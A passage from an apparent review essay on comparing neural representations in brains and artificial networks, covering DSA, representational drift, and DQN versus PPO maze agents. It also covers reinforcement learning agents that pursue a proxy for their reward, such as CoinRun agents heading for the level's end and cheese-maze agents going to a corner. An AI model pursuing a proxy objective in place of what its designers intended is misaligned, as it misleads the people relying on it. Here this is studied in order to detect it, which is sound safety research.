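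Ordinary training of the artificial networks led to only one part of the range of mechanisms that work. This suggests a problem with seed baselines, since an agent trained by another method could fall well outside a baseline from such networks and still have the same objective. Even a single animal may not provide a fixed standard. *Diverse and flexible behavioral strategies arise in recurrent neural networks* reports, in reviewing earlier experiments, that mice can change their decision strategy within a session.

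### What recurrent networks have in common

A larger study of artificial networks found that the networks' geometry varied more than their dynamics. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. The networks covered every combination of four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty, with 30 random seeds for each combination.

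They compared the networks with CKA and with SVCCA, which keeps the principal components that explain most of the variance and then applies canonical correlation analysis. Both measures grouped the networks by architecture and activation function, although all the networks performed their tasks well. On a version of the rats' task, trained ReLU networks were more similar by SVCCA to untrained ReLU networks than to trained tanh networks, so the choice of activation function affected the similarity score more than training did.

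To compare the dynamics, the researchers looked for fixed points, which are states that a network stays in, or leaves only very slowly, while its input is constant. In one task, a network had to remember the last value, +1 or −1, on each of three channels. The typical solution had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of values, arranged like the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points between them directed the activity to the correct corner when an input changed. The researchers drew each network's fixed points and the routes between them as a graph, and these graphs were very similar across architectures.

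The other tasks gave similar results, with some exceptions. Networks that had to produce a sine wave all had one fixed point for each requested frequency, with a slightly unstable oscillation around it. On the networks' version of the rats' task, all architectures approximated a line attractor, but the arrangement of fixed points along it varied with the activation function. Architectures with gates, which control how much of the old state a network keeps, also spread the accumulated evidence over more dimensions than simple networks did.

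This agreement is incomplete, because the method can compare only networks with the same number of fixed points. In the memory task, the researchers discarded networks with an unusual number, which made up less than 10% of the total. A safety researcher would especially want to examine those outliers. The line attractors are also consistent with the variety that Pagan and colleagues found, since all three of their mechanisms assume a line attractor, and networks that share one can still differ in how evidence reaches it.

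### Dynamical similarity analysis

Finding fixed points requires access to a network's equations, which nobody has for a brain. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, developed dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) to compare dynamics using only recorded activity. The method has three steps:

1. Combine the activity at each moment with the activity at a number of earlier moments. This longer description can make complicated dynamics approximately linear.
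2. Fit a matrix A to each system that predicts the next combined state from the current one.
3. Find the rotation or reflection that makes the two matrices as similar as possible, and report the remaining difference.

For systems x and y, the distance is the minimum of

‖Aₓ − CA_yC⁻¹‖

over all orthogonal matrices C. Procrustes distance aligns the activations themselves, whereas DSA aligns the rules by which they change.

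Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on 240 recurrent networks trained on the three-channel memory task. Procrustes distance grouped the networks by architecture, as SVCCA had done, but the DSA distances were all close to zero. A classifier that used the DSA distances could identify a network's architecture barely better than chance.

They also tested the opposite case by simulating three kinds of system that make a perceptual decision in different ways. One had two stable states, one had a line attractor, and one had a single stable state to which the activity always returned. They adjusted the inputs so that all three produced the same average trajectories. Procrustes distance on these averages could not separate the systems, but DSA separated them almost perfectly. It could use the noise in individual trials, which shows how a system responds when it is disturbed. However, the result depends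 on good settings. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) reports that DSA distinguishes a harder version of these systems when its settings, such as the number of earlier time points, are optimal.

DSA therefore avoids some false alarms that architecture causes under geometric measures, and it detects some differences that they miss. But Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, argue that neither a small nor a large DSA distance settles whether two systems perform the same computation. They define sameness by topological conjugacy. Two systems with update rules f and g are conjugate if some one-to-one relabelling h of states satisfies

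h(f(x)) = g(h(x))

for every state x. Updating the first system and then relabelling its state must give the same result as relabelling the state and then updating the second system.

A relabelling of states restricts how the two systems' matrices can be related. This relation is generally not a rotation, so DSA can report a large distance between conjugate systems. Some rotations also don't correspond to any relabelling, so DSA can report a small distance between systems that are not conjugate. Godara and colleagues' alternative searches only matrices that come from candidate relabellings. In their tests it identified conjugate systems that DSA missed, but they had given it a family of candidates that included the right one, and nobody would know which family to choose for two large networks.

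Both methods leave out the readout, as do comparisons of a single hidden layer, so neither can establish which objective a network has. The original method also fits one matrix to activity that reflects both inputs and internal connections, although the difference between them matters in Pagan and colleagues' theory. The Kempner Institute's *InputDSA* separates the effects of inputs from those of internal connections before comparing systems.

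### Representational drift

The activity of a single brain can also change substantially without any new training. Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020) tracked 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, a preprint that *Nature* published in revised form in 2021. The neurons were in the piriform cortex, which many researchers had thought determines the identity of a smell. Every eight days, the mice smelled the same four or eight neutral odours seven times each, with no task to perform.

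| Interval between measurements | Share of variance in odour responses explained by the earlier measurement |
|---|---|
| Same day | 94% |
| 8 days | 52% |
| 16 days | 31% |
| 24 days | 22% |
| 32 days | 8% |

Only 2.8% of the neurons responded stably throughout. A linear classifier trained to identify odours on the first day performed close to chance after 32 days, but a classifier trained and tested on the same day still worked nearly as well as before. The share of neurons that responded to an odour also stayed about the same. The brain area therefore still distinguished the odours, but with different neurons.

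This problem also affects RSA, even though RSA does not require neurons to match. The pattern of similarities between odours changed as well, and after several weeks it was approaching the pattern expected if the odours had been randomly relabelled. This result applies to very different odours, and a pattern among closely related ones might be more stable.

In a further experiment, the researchers paired one odour with a foot shock. The mice kept trying to escape that odour throughout the experiment, but its representation drifted about as fast as those of neutral odours. This is direct evidence that a learned response can persist while activity in a brain area changes. It is weaker evidence that the area can do the same job with different activity, because other areas also receive information about smells and may have controlled the escape attempts.

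### Why representations drift

Schoonover and colleagues suggest that the piriform cortex learns continually and overwrites what it has learned. When mice smelled an odour every day, its representation changed by 0.4 degrees per day, compared with 0.9 for unfamiliar odours, where 0 degrees means identical directions of activity and 90 degrees means unrelated ones. Once the daily exposure stopped, the representations of both kinds of odour drifted by about 1 degree per day. The researchers think the area is especially prone to drift because its connections have little orderly structure.

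Others attribute part of the drift in the brain to behaviour. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* reports that arousal and running change activity across many brain areas, including areas whose neurons do not reliably represent the images the animals see. If an animal becomes calmer over several weeks, its neural activity may change even if its neurons still prefer the same images. Schoonover and colleagues reject changes in internal state as the cause of their results, because the responses moved steadily away from the originals instead of fluctuating around a constant average. This rules out random day-to-day variation, but perhaps not a slow trend in arousal.

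A third possibility is that the drift starts earlier in the olfactory system. *Adult-neurogenesis allows for representational stability and flexibility in early olfactory system* uses a simulated network to link drift in the piriform cortex to new neurons in the olfactory bulb, the preceding stage. Responses in the bulb are relatively stable over months, according to *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb*. Reviewers of an earlier version of the simulation study questioned whether new neurons replace old ones as quickly as the model seemed to assume. They also objected that the model connects the two areas at random, although recent studies have found structure in these connections. The second objection also counts against Schoonover and colleagues' explanation.

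Drift rates vary with the brain area and the stimulus. *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024) notes that in the visual cortex of mice, responses to moving stripes were stable for weeks while responses to natural films changed considerably. No single rate is therefore normal for every brain area, and probably none is normal for every layer of an artificial network. An artificial network's weights stay fixed after training, so it does not drift in this way unless someone trains it further. Given the mouse results, a change in its activations after further training would not be enough to show that its function had changed.

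### The noise ceiling

Noisy recordings and differences between subjects limit how high a similarity score can be. Neuroscientists using RSA therefore often estimate a noise ceiling, the best score that any model could be expected to reach on the data. The estimate is usually a range. For the lower end, they correlate each subject's pattern of similarities with the average pattern of the other subjects. For the upper end, they include the subject in the average, which makes the score slightly too high because the subject's own noise appears in both patterns.

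Suppose seven animals share one underlying pattern, and noise contributes as much variance to each animal's data as the pattern does. A model that matched the pattern perfectly would have an expected correlation of about 0.71 with each animal, and the noise ceiling would range from about 0.65 to 0.76. A score of 0.7 would then leave little room for improvement, although it looks mediocre on a scale that ends at 1.

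The word "noise" is misleading here because this ceiling treats real differences between individuals as noise. If some rats use a fast mechanism and others a slow one, the average may describe none of them well. Researchers can separate real differences from measurement noise by measuring each individual twice. Suppose two rats' patterns correlate at 0.45. If each rat's pattern also correlates at only 0.5 with its own pattern from a second session, measurement noise explains most of the difference between the rats. The standard correction for unreliable measurements divides 0.45 by 0.5, which gives 0.9. If each rat's two patterns instead correlate at 0.9, the corrected value is only 0.5, and the rats really differ.

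Measurements of artificial networks contain almost no noise. A network with fixed weights and no active random components gives practically the same activations each time it receives the same input. The main uncertainty comes from the choice of inputs. Researchers can assess this uncertainty by repeating the comparison with different samples of inputs.

The seed baseline is the closest counterpart to the noise ceiling across subjects. Like that ceiling, it may include several real mechanisms, so a model that falls inside it may use a different computation from the others. Maheswaranathan and colleagues' results are another reason to build the baseline from a single architecture.

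### Inferring goals from rats' choices

None of these studies tried to find out whether two animals had different goals. In *States as goal-directed concepts*, Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023) argue that an agent's goals determine which situations it treats as equivalent. Someone who is cold may group objects by whether they can produce heat, while the same person when hungry may group them by whether they are edible.

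In *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025), Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon define an experience as a sequence of observations and actions, and a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. Distributions that the agent ranks equally form a "telic state". If a hungry rat cares only about its chance of getting food, two routes with the same chance belong to the same state, however different they look or feel. The rat's telic states change when its goal changes. They contrast this theory with standard reinforcement learning, which usually treats the description of the world and the reward as separate parts that a designer supplies.

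The evidence in the 2023 paper is much narrower than the theory. It comes from an existing experiment in which an odour told rats whether sugar water was available on the left, the right or both sides. In each block of trials, one side gave a larger amount or a shorter delay than the other. Amir and colleagues assumed that a rat's goal was a weighted sum of three differences: large minus small amounts, short minus long delays, and right minus left choices. They fitted the weights to each rat's record and to the records of simulated animals that chose at random.

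The real rats had significantly larger weights for amount and delay than the random choosers, but not for side. This is good evidence that the rats preferred larger and earlier rewards. However, the method could only find goals made up of these three quantities. Because the total is linear and the weights have a fixed overall length, the best weights are proportional to the average differences in the record. The weights therefore summarise what a rat obtained, so a rat that obtained large rewards through some habit would get the same weights as one that pursued them.

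Amir and colleagues did not analyse neural activity in this experiment. They defined the telic states from the fitted goals, so the results do not test whether rats' brains represent situations in this way. An agent may also represent distinctions that its goal does not require, just as the coin-seeker could have a unit for the exit that its policy ignores. One could test the theory by recording neural activity from the same rats in the same maze when they are hungry and when they are thirsty, and checking whether it groups routes by the outcome the rats currently want. The comparison would have to control for arousal and movement, which can change neural activity even when the goal stays the same.

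## DQN and PPO agents that solve the same maze

Pagan and colleagues' rats worked for the same reward but differed in how they computed their decisions, and it is unclear why. With artificial agents, researchers can vary the possible causes. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two agents on the same maze with different learning algorithms. Both learned to solve it, but their networks differed in which locations they represented as similar.

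### Learning values and learning a policy

One agent learned with DQN (deep Q-network), the algorithm that Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. DQN is value-based. For each action a in a state s, the network outputs an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, usually slightly less than 1. The agent has no separate policy. Apart from some random exploration during training, it takes whichever action has the highest estimate. If the action brings a reward r and leads to a state s′, the loss is

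(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²,

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′.

The other agent learned with PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO is a policy-gradient algorithm, so its network outputs a probability for each action, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. Let ρ be an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let Â be an estimate of how much better the action was than the policy's average result in that state. PPO maximises the average of

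min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â).

The clip function keeps ρ within ε of 1 (Halvagal and colleagues used an ε of 0.2), which removes the incentive to change the policy a lot in one update. To estimate Â, PPO also trains a critic, which predicts the future reward from each state. If the critic shares layers with the actor, the part that chooses actions, the training loss also includes the critic's squared error, multiplied by a weight c₁.

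A DQN must predict how much reward actions will bring, even those the agent rarely takes, while a PPO actor only has to favour the right action.

### Task symmetry and action symmetry

Halvagal and colleagues asked which states each network would treat as alike, and considered two possible groupings. They illustrated the first with a two-by-two grid, where the agent can move up, down, left or right and gets a reward for reaching the top right square. The table assumes a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9.

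| Square | Best action | Value of the square |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | Up or right | 0.9 |
| Bottom right | Up | 1 |
| Top left | Right | 1 |

Reflecting the grid in the diagonal from bottom left to top right swaps the top left and bottom right squares. If "up" also swaps with "right", and "down" with "left", every move has the same consequences as before, so the two squares are equivalent under a symmetry of the task. An agent that exploits this symmetry has only 8 action values to learn instead of 16. This kind of reduction is called an MDP homomorphism, after the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of these tasks.

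The second grouping puts two states together if the agent takes the same action in both. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces a version of this idea to Jong and Stone, who called it policy irrelevance. In the small grid, the two symmetric squares require different actions, so they are in different groups. If the agent starts by going up, the bottom left and bottom right squares are in the same group, although they are at different distances from the goal.

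van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, explain how values and policies behave under such symmetries. Symmetric states have the same optimal value, whereas the best action changes along with the state. One would therefore expect a loss based on values to favour the first grouping and a loss based on actions to favour the second. The argument is not airtight for DQN, because its network outputs a value for every action. Going up is worth 1 in the bottom right square, but only 0.9 in the top left one, where the agent hits a wall and loses a step. A DQN network therefore cannot represent the two squares identically and still give the right outputs.

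### The maze experiment

The maze simulates the labyrinth from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which studied how mice learn. Reaching the goal takes six choices between two corridors. The agents saw the maze from above, received a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, and had 200 steps per attempt. Both networks had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers of 128 units, and differed only in their outputs. In the PPO network, the actor and critic shared all four layers. Halvagal and colleagues trained both agents until they solved the maze consistently.

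Halvagal and colleagues then recorded each layer's activations for every state, subtracted the mean, and computed the cosine similarity of every pair of states. Cosine similarity is 1 if two activation vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The researchers averaged the similarities within each network over three sets of pairs: pairs equivalent under a task symmetry, pairs with the same best action, and all pairs. In RSA, researchers usually correlate one network's similarities with another's instead.

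In the DQN network, symmetric states had similar representations, while states with the same best action had low average similarity. The PPO network showed the reverse. DQN's grouping appeared in the fully connected layers and became stronger deeper in the maze. PPO's grouping extended through the fully connected layers into the actor and critic outputs.

The main comparison used one network per algorithm, so it does not show how much the pattern varies between agents that differ only in random seed. Halvagal and colleagues later retrained both agents on a smaller maze and found the same contrast, so it is less likely to be an accident of the seed.

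### Overlap, data collection and timing

Grouping states by symmetry overlaps with grouping them by best action, but not enough to make the contrast between the agents meaningless. In this maze, 2.4% of state pairs are symmetric and 30% have the same best action. Of the symmetric pairs, 62% also have the same best action, but only 5% of the pairs with the same best action are symmetric. PPO's grouping therefore cannot be a by-product of symmetry. Even if DQN's network groups states only by symmetry, it should show some similarity between states with the same best action, and it did show a little. A stricter test would compare symmetric pairs that require different actions with non-symmetric pairs that require the same one.

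Distance from the goal is harder to rule out as an explanation. Two squares ten steps from the goal have the same value, even if one is on the direct route, the other is in a dead end, and no symmetry relates them. Halvagal and colleagues acknowledge that in this maze, the value function induces the same structure as the symmetry. DQN may therefore have grouped states by value, which would also produce the symmetry in its representations.

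The algorithms also learn from different data, DQN from a store of old experience and PPO only from what its current policy has just done. To separate the effect of the data from that of the loss, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent with Deep SARSA, which learns action values like DQN but uses fresh experience like PPO. Its network grouped states by task symmetry, as DQN's did, and only weakly by action. This is good evidence that the loss shapes the representation more than the source of the data does.

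The control has a weakness, though. Deep SARSA needed a smaller maze with four levels of choices, random starting points, and extra rewards based on the distance to the goal. Symmetric states are equally far from the goal, so these rewards may have strengthened the grouping.

Halvagal and colleagues also followed the DQN and PPO networks through training. At first, almost all pairs of states became more similar. Each network then kept the similarities characteristic of its algorithm and lost others. This pattern emerged before the network's performance peaked, so a developer who compared activations during training might notice a difference between two agents before their final scores were available. In this case, the difference would show which algorithm had trained each agent.

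### The same reward with different training losses

The "learning objective" in the paper's title means the training loss, not an objective that the agent learned. DQN and PPO have different losses, but both agents received the same reward and reached the same goal. The large difference between their representations is therefore not evidence that they learned different objectives.

The experiment also does not prove that the agents learned identical objectives. The analysis assigns one best action to each location, which makes sense only if the goal stays in one place. In that case, an agent that learned to go to that place would behave just like one that learned to find the reward wherever it was. Moving the goal would distinguish these objectives. Until someone does that, the best reading is that the losses are enough to explain the difference and that nothing in the results points to different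 objectives.

Different losses can even produce different representations within one agent. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) trained PPO agents with separate actor and critic networks on 16 video games. The table shows how the information in each network differed from that in a single shared network.

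| Information in the activations | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which action the agent took between two successive states | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states follow one another | −96% | +324% |
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |

Garcin and colleagues illustrate the reason with an imagined agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects them. The actor only needs to distinguish sound parts from defective ones. The critic needs to know how many parts are left, because that determines how much reward remains. A representation containing only what the critic needs would not support a good policy. The separation is not complete, because the actor's information about future reward increases. Garcin and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the critic's influence on which situations the agent visits.

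If the actor and critic share layers, the features those layers learn depend on which loss has more influence. The textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a dominant critic loss can make shared features good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy. Halvagal and colleagues think the actor dominated in their PPO network, whose critic also estimated values less accurately than DQN did. If so, a PPO agent with a much larger critic loss weight, c₁, might have looked more like the DQN agent. A difference in that weight alone could then make an agent appear to have learned a different objective.

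The training loss also affects representations in networks trained with other algorithms. *Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs* (2021) used RSA to compare eight image-processing networks with identical architectures, trained on the same family of images. One was trained by reinforcement learning, and the others with supervised or unsupervised losses. The reinforcement learner's representations differed from those of the other seven.

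A seed baseline for detecting different objectives should come from agents trained with the same algorithm and loss weights as the suspect agent, because a baseline of DQN agents would probably flag a harmless PPO agent. Agents trained with the same algorithm can still learn different goals. Langosco and colleagues, for example, used PPO to train agents that pursued a proxy for their reward.

### Testing named groupings

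Halvagal and colleagues specified in advance which pairs of states should have similar representations under each hypothesis, then checked those pairs. An overall score such as CKA could have shown that the DQN and PPO networks differed, but not how they differed.

The same approach could help with learned objectives if researchers have candidate goals in mind. In the invented example with the large layout unit, CKA barely distinguished the coin-seeker from the exit-seeker, even though the coin and exit were on opposite sides half of the time. The coin-seeker's coin unit is ±1 and its layout unit is ±3, so the cosine similarity of two states is the product of their coin values plus the product of their layout values, divided by 10. This similarity averages 0.1 over many pairs with the coin on the same side and 0 over pairs with the exit on the same side. For the exit-seeker, the two averages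 are reversed.

The difference is small but easy to measure in a network without noise, and it identifies the feature involved. If the coin and exit are always on the same side, however, the two groupings are identical and both averages are 0.1 for both agents. Like a probe, the test needs inputs where the coin and exit are on different sides, and it cannot show whether the policy uses the coin unit.

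Cosine similarity can also miss features that affect behaviour, as Halvagal and colleagues' results show. The DQN agent chose the right actions, and its output layer computes the action values directly from the last hidden layer, so that layer must contain the information needed to pick the best action in a linearly readable form. Yet states with the same best action had low average similarity, presumably because the information lay in low-variance directions, which have little effect on cosine similarity. Low similarity within a group of states is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks information about what those states have in common.

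PPO's low score for task symmetry is similarly ambiguous. Its network may have represented symmetric states differently but systematically, so that one linear map converts the activations for any state into those for its mirror image. Halvagal and colleagues propose fitting such a map next. They also suggest other measures, including CKA and mutual information, which might reveal structure that cosine similarity misses.

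### Weaker results in Cartpole and Pong

Halvagal and colleagues looked for the same contrast in two other tasks. In Cartpole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, and a mirrored state requires the opposite push. Pong is a table-tennis video game that is roughly symmetric from top to bottom. The researchers could not work out all the symmetries of either task, so they used mirrored states as a partial substitute. They also grouped states by the action each trained agent chose, because they did not know the best action.

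Halvagal and colleagues sampled 500 Cartpole states and their mirror images. Only the DQN network represented mirrored states as more similar than random pairs. But both networks represented states with the same chosen action as similar and states with opposite actions as dissimilar, so the contrast from the maze only partly reappeared. In Cartpole, the PPO agent also had entirely separate actor and critic networks, which removed the competition between losses that the researchers had used to explain its representation in the maze.

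In Pong, the contrast was in the expected direction but weaker. DQN's representations of mirrored states were only slightly more similar than average. PPO grouped states by action only in the late layers, most clearly in the actor's output, where some grouping is almost inevitable because that output determines the action. Mirroring may have had a weak effect partly because convolutional layers process small patches of an image and may not easily capture a symmetry of the whole screen.

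### Transfer between Atari games

Agents with equal scores may differ in how well they learn a new task. Halvagal and colleagues expected DQN to transfer better than PPO between games with reflection symmetry, because DQN's representations reflect the structure of the environment and not just the actions that one game requires. They trained agents on one Atari game for 10 million steps, replaced the output layer, and continued training on another game, with three random seeds per condition. The table shows average rewards over the last 200 episodes, first without and then with training on the first game.

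| First game | Second game | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Breakout | 4.15 → 4.90 | 5.13 → 4.73 |
| Space Invaders | Breakout | 4.15 → 5.45 | 5.13 → 5.06 |
| Breakout | Pong | 11.78 → 12.69 | 2.12 → −1.67 |
| Space Invaders | Pong | 11.78 → 5.89 | 2.12 → −2.05 |
| Breakout | Space Invaders | 19.27 → 19.29 | 15.72 → 15.17 |
| Pong | Space Invaders | 19.27 → 20.17 | 15.72 → 16.82 |

Training on an earlier game helped DQN in four cases, made almost no difference in one and badly hurt it in one. It helped PPO in only one case. However, just one of DQN's gains, from Space Invaders to Breakout, is larger than the standard deviation reported for training without the first game. DQN was also far better than PPO at Pong from the start, so the agents were not evenly matched. When the researchers trained agents on the first game for 200 million steps, using a single seed, transfer was mostly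 neutral or negative. They suspect that such long training makes networks less able to learn.

Halvagal and colleagues link DQN's failure to transfer from Space Invaders to Pong to a change in the symmetry's direction. This explanation is doubtful because the direction also changes between Breakout and Pong, where earlier training helped DQN slightly. They describe the link between symmetry and transfer as a correlation, and suggest testing it by adding a loss that makes PPO group symmetric states. If the link is causal, two agents with the same objective could respond differently to the same fine-tuning because they represent the task differently.

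### The same model with different prompts

The last experiment used a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, without further training. Halvagal and colleagues described a smaller maze in text as a tree of 15 numbered locations and asked the model to navigate from each location to a fixed goal. They wrote the description in six formats, including a diagram drawn with text characters and a shuffled list of connections, and recorded the model's activations after the prompt named the starting location.

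Locations with the same best action had similar representations in every format. The researchers tested for task symmetry by comparing symmetric locations with locations at the same depth in the tree. The original maze experiment lacked this control. Representations of symmetric locations were more similar than this baseline when the prompt contained the diagram and, to a lesser extent, when it listed the connections in order. The other formats described the same maze but showed no such effect.

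The model's weights were the same throughout, so neither training nor a lasting change in objective can explain the difference. Anyone comparing two language models would need to give them identical prompts, preferably in several wordings. Halvagal and colleagues also speculate that policy-gradient training on human preferences may push language models towards grouping situations by action, at the expense of task structure. If so, such training could change a model's representations considerably without changing what it pursues, but nobody has yet tested this for task symmetries.

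The method also assumes that each observation corresponds to exactly one state, which is true when an agent sees the whole maze from above. An agent that sees only the corridor in front of it may receive the same image in two different places and need its memory to tell them apart. Its activations then depend on where it has been, so a researcher would have to decide which histories count as equivalent and group those instead of single observations.

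## Maze agents that learned a proxy for the reward

The DQN and PPO agents represented their maze differently, but nothing suggested that they had learned different objectives. Other game-playing agents have learned goals that clearly differ from their reward, and agents that differ only in their random seed have sometimes learned different goals. These agents are useful for testing whether representations reveal objectives, because they behave alike in training and researchers can measure how their goals differ outside it. Very few researchers have compared their representations so far.

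### CoinRun and the cheese maze

Langosco and colleagues adapted several games from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels automatically, and trained agents on them with PPO. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the level. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and went to the end of the level, still handling the obstacles competently.

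In a maze game, the agent was a mouse and the reward was a piece of cheese, which was always in the top right corner during training. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse went to the corner anyway. In another version, the reward was a yellow line in a random position. When later given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, so this choice is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to look for lines.

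An agent can learn a proxy that doesn't match the reward perfectly. In a fourth game, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded for each chest it opened. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it could use only half of them.

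In a small grid world, Langosco and colleagues also tested their formal method for distinguishing agents that pursue the wrong goal from agents that have lost their skill. They estimated a probability of over 99% that the agent had a goal, both for an agent that found the goal wherever it was and for one that kept returning to the goal's old location. The estimate was about 7% for an agent that got stuck when it started from a new position. This calculation is intractable for most larger environments, so in the other games they inferred the goal from the agent's behavior.

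### How often the goal has to move

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun, and more randomisation reduced it further. Agents that had never trained with a randomly placed coin still reached it somewhat more often than an agent would if the coin were invisible, so the coin may have influenced them weakly.

The researchers varied the size of the region of the maze where the cheese could appear during training, from a single square to 16 by 16. Agents trained with larger regions found the cheese more often when it could be anywhere in the maze. But they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, by which point the corner was an imperfect guide to the cheese even in training.

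*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses when training can leave a proxy in place. It calls a level distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible true return by more than a chosen amount. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. For example, if the cheese lies on the only route to the corner, a corner-seeker collects it on the way, so training does not discourage corner-seeking.

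Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most α in average return. If α is no larger than ε, and training can stop at any policy within ε of the optimum, it can stop at this one. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. In CoinRun's 2% condition, α was at most 0.02, yet those levels changed what most agents learned to do.

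Abdel Sadek and colleagues also study training in which an adversary keeps choosing levels where the agent's return falls furthest short of the best possible. Any policy within ε of the optimum for this training is also within ε of the best true return on every mixture of levels. In their grid-world experiments, agents trained this way were less prone to pursue the proxy than agents trained on randomly drawn levels, though some still did.

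The adversary can find separating inputs without anyone guessing the proxy. Athanasiadis and colleagues similarly used synthetic images to find such inputs for image classifiers. A researcher could reuse the adversary's levels to compare two agents' representations. But the method requires the correct reward in every new level, which is easy to supply for the cheese task and much harder for many real tasks.

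### An actor and a critic with different proxies

The CoinRun agent's behaviour fits both the objectives "move right" and "go to the wall at the end of the level". To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues let the agent walk through the end wall. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it kept moving right.

The critic, which estimates future reward, had learned a different proxy. On 950 images from various points in the levels, its estimates were much higher near the end, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. When the agent could pass through the wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the agent went through. An agent that followed its critic would have stayed at the wall or gone back to it.

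An analyst who inferred the agent's objective from the critic would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour. If the actor and critic share layers, as they did in Halvagal and colleagues' maze agent, comparisons of those layers can mislead in the same way. A unit that detects the end wall could mainly serve the critic, so two agents could differ in that unit even though their actors pursue the same goal. Researchers should check whether a difference affects the actor's choices before treating it as a difference in the agent's objective.

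### A thousand agents that differ only in their seed

A single agent's preference could be an accident of its random seed. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) investigated this by training more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the yellow-line maze and testing them in over 10 million episodes. In the original maze, shrinking the images before they reached the agent made the lines invisible about half the time but the gems only about 20% of the time, which could have favoured the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects to remove this difference. They also fixed the maze at 5 by 5 squares and removed dead ends, so that an agent could always reach either object without crossing the other. Training then took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours.

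The researchers trained 100 agents for each main experiment. Each agent's seed determined its initial weights and training levels. They then tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels with two objects, and measured its preference for an object as the share of levels in which it reached that object first. Trained agents took about four steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for random play. An agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated a share of 80% as a full preference.

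Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, consistent with the original finding, but several competent agents had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred it and others preferred the gem. Retraining with a new seed could therefore change what an agent pursued without affecting its competence.

The explanation is that the network receives an image as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either of those channels. An agent that learned to use the green channel can also find a green line, but has difficulty detecting a red one. The apparent preference for colour or shape was therefore largely a preference for one channel.

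To test this explanation, the researchers trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between these lines explained 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line, which supports the explanation but leaves much of the variation unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have responded to shape as well.

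Rarer preferences appeared in a larger group. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line, which is visible in all three color channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one agent in 512 has an unusual preference, a seed baseline of 100 agents has about an 18% chance of including one.

### Why these agents suit a test of representation comparison

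The agents have the same architecture, algorithm and reward, so none of these can explain differences between their activations. Nearly all of them solve the training task in about the same number of steps. Each agent also has a measured preference in situations that never occurred in training, so a similarity measure can be tested on whether it predicts that preference. None of the cases from image classification or neuroscience combines all these features.

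The objective also varies across seeds in this population, which violates an assumption of seed baselines. An agent that prefers green lines would therefore fall within the baseline and escape detection. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes the more general problem that a policy can be consistent on the states it visits and highly variable elsewhere. Before using a baseline, researchers need to test its agents on inputs that separate the objectives, then group the agents by what they pursue.

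The background may determine whether training levels could reveal the agents' preferences. A pure yellow line has the same value in the red and green channels. On a black background, a unit that detects the line through red could therefore respond the same way as one that detects it through green, as in the invented example when the coin and the exit are always on the same side. Textured backgrounds look different in the two channels, so the units' responses could differ there even while the agents take the same actions. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents on both kinds of background but did not analyse their activations.

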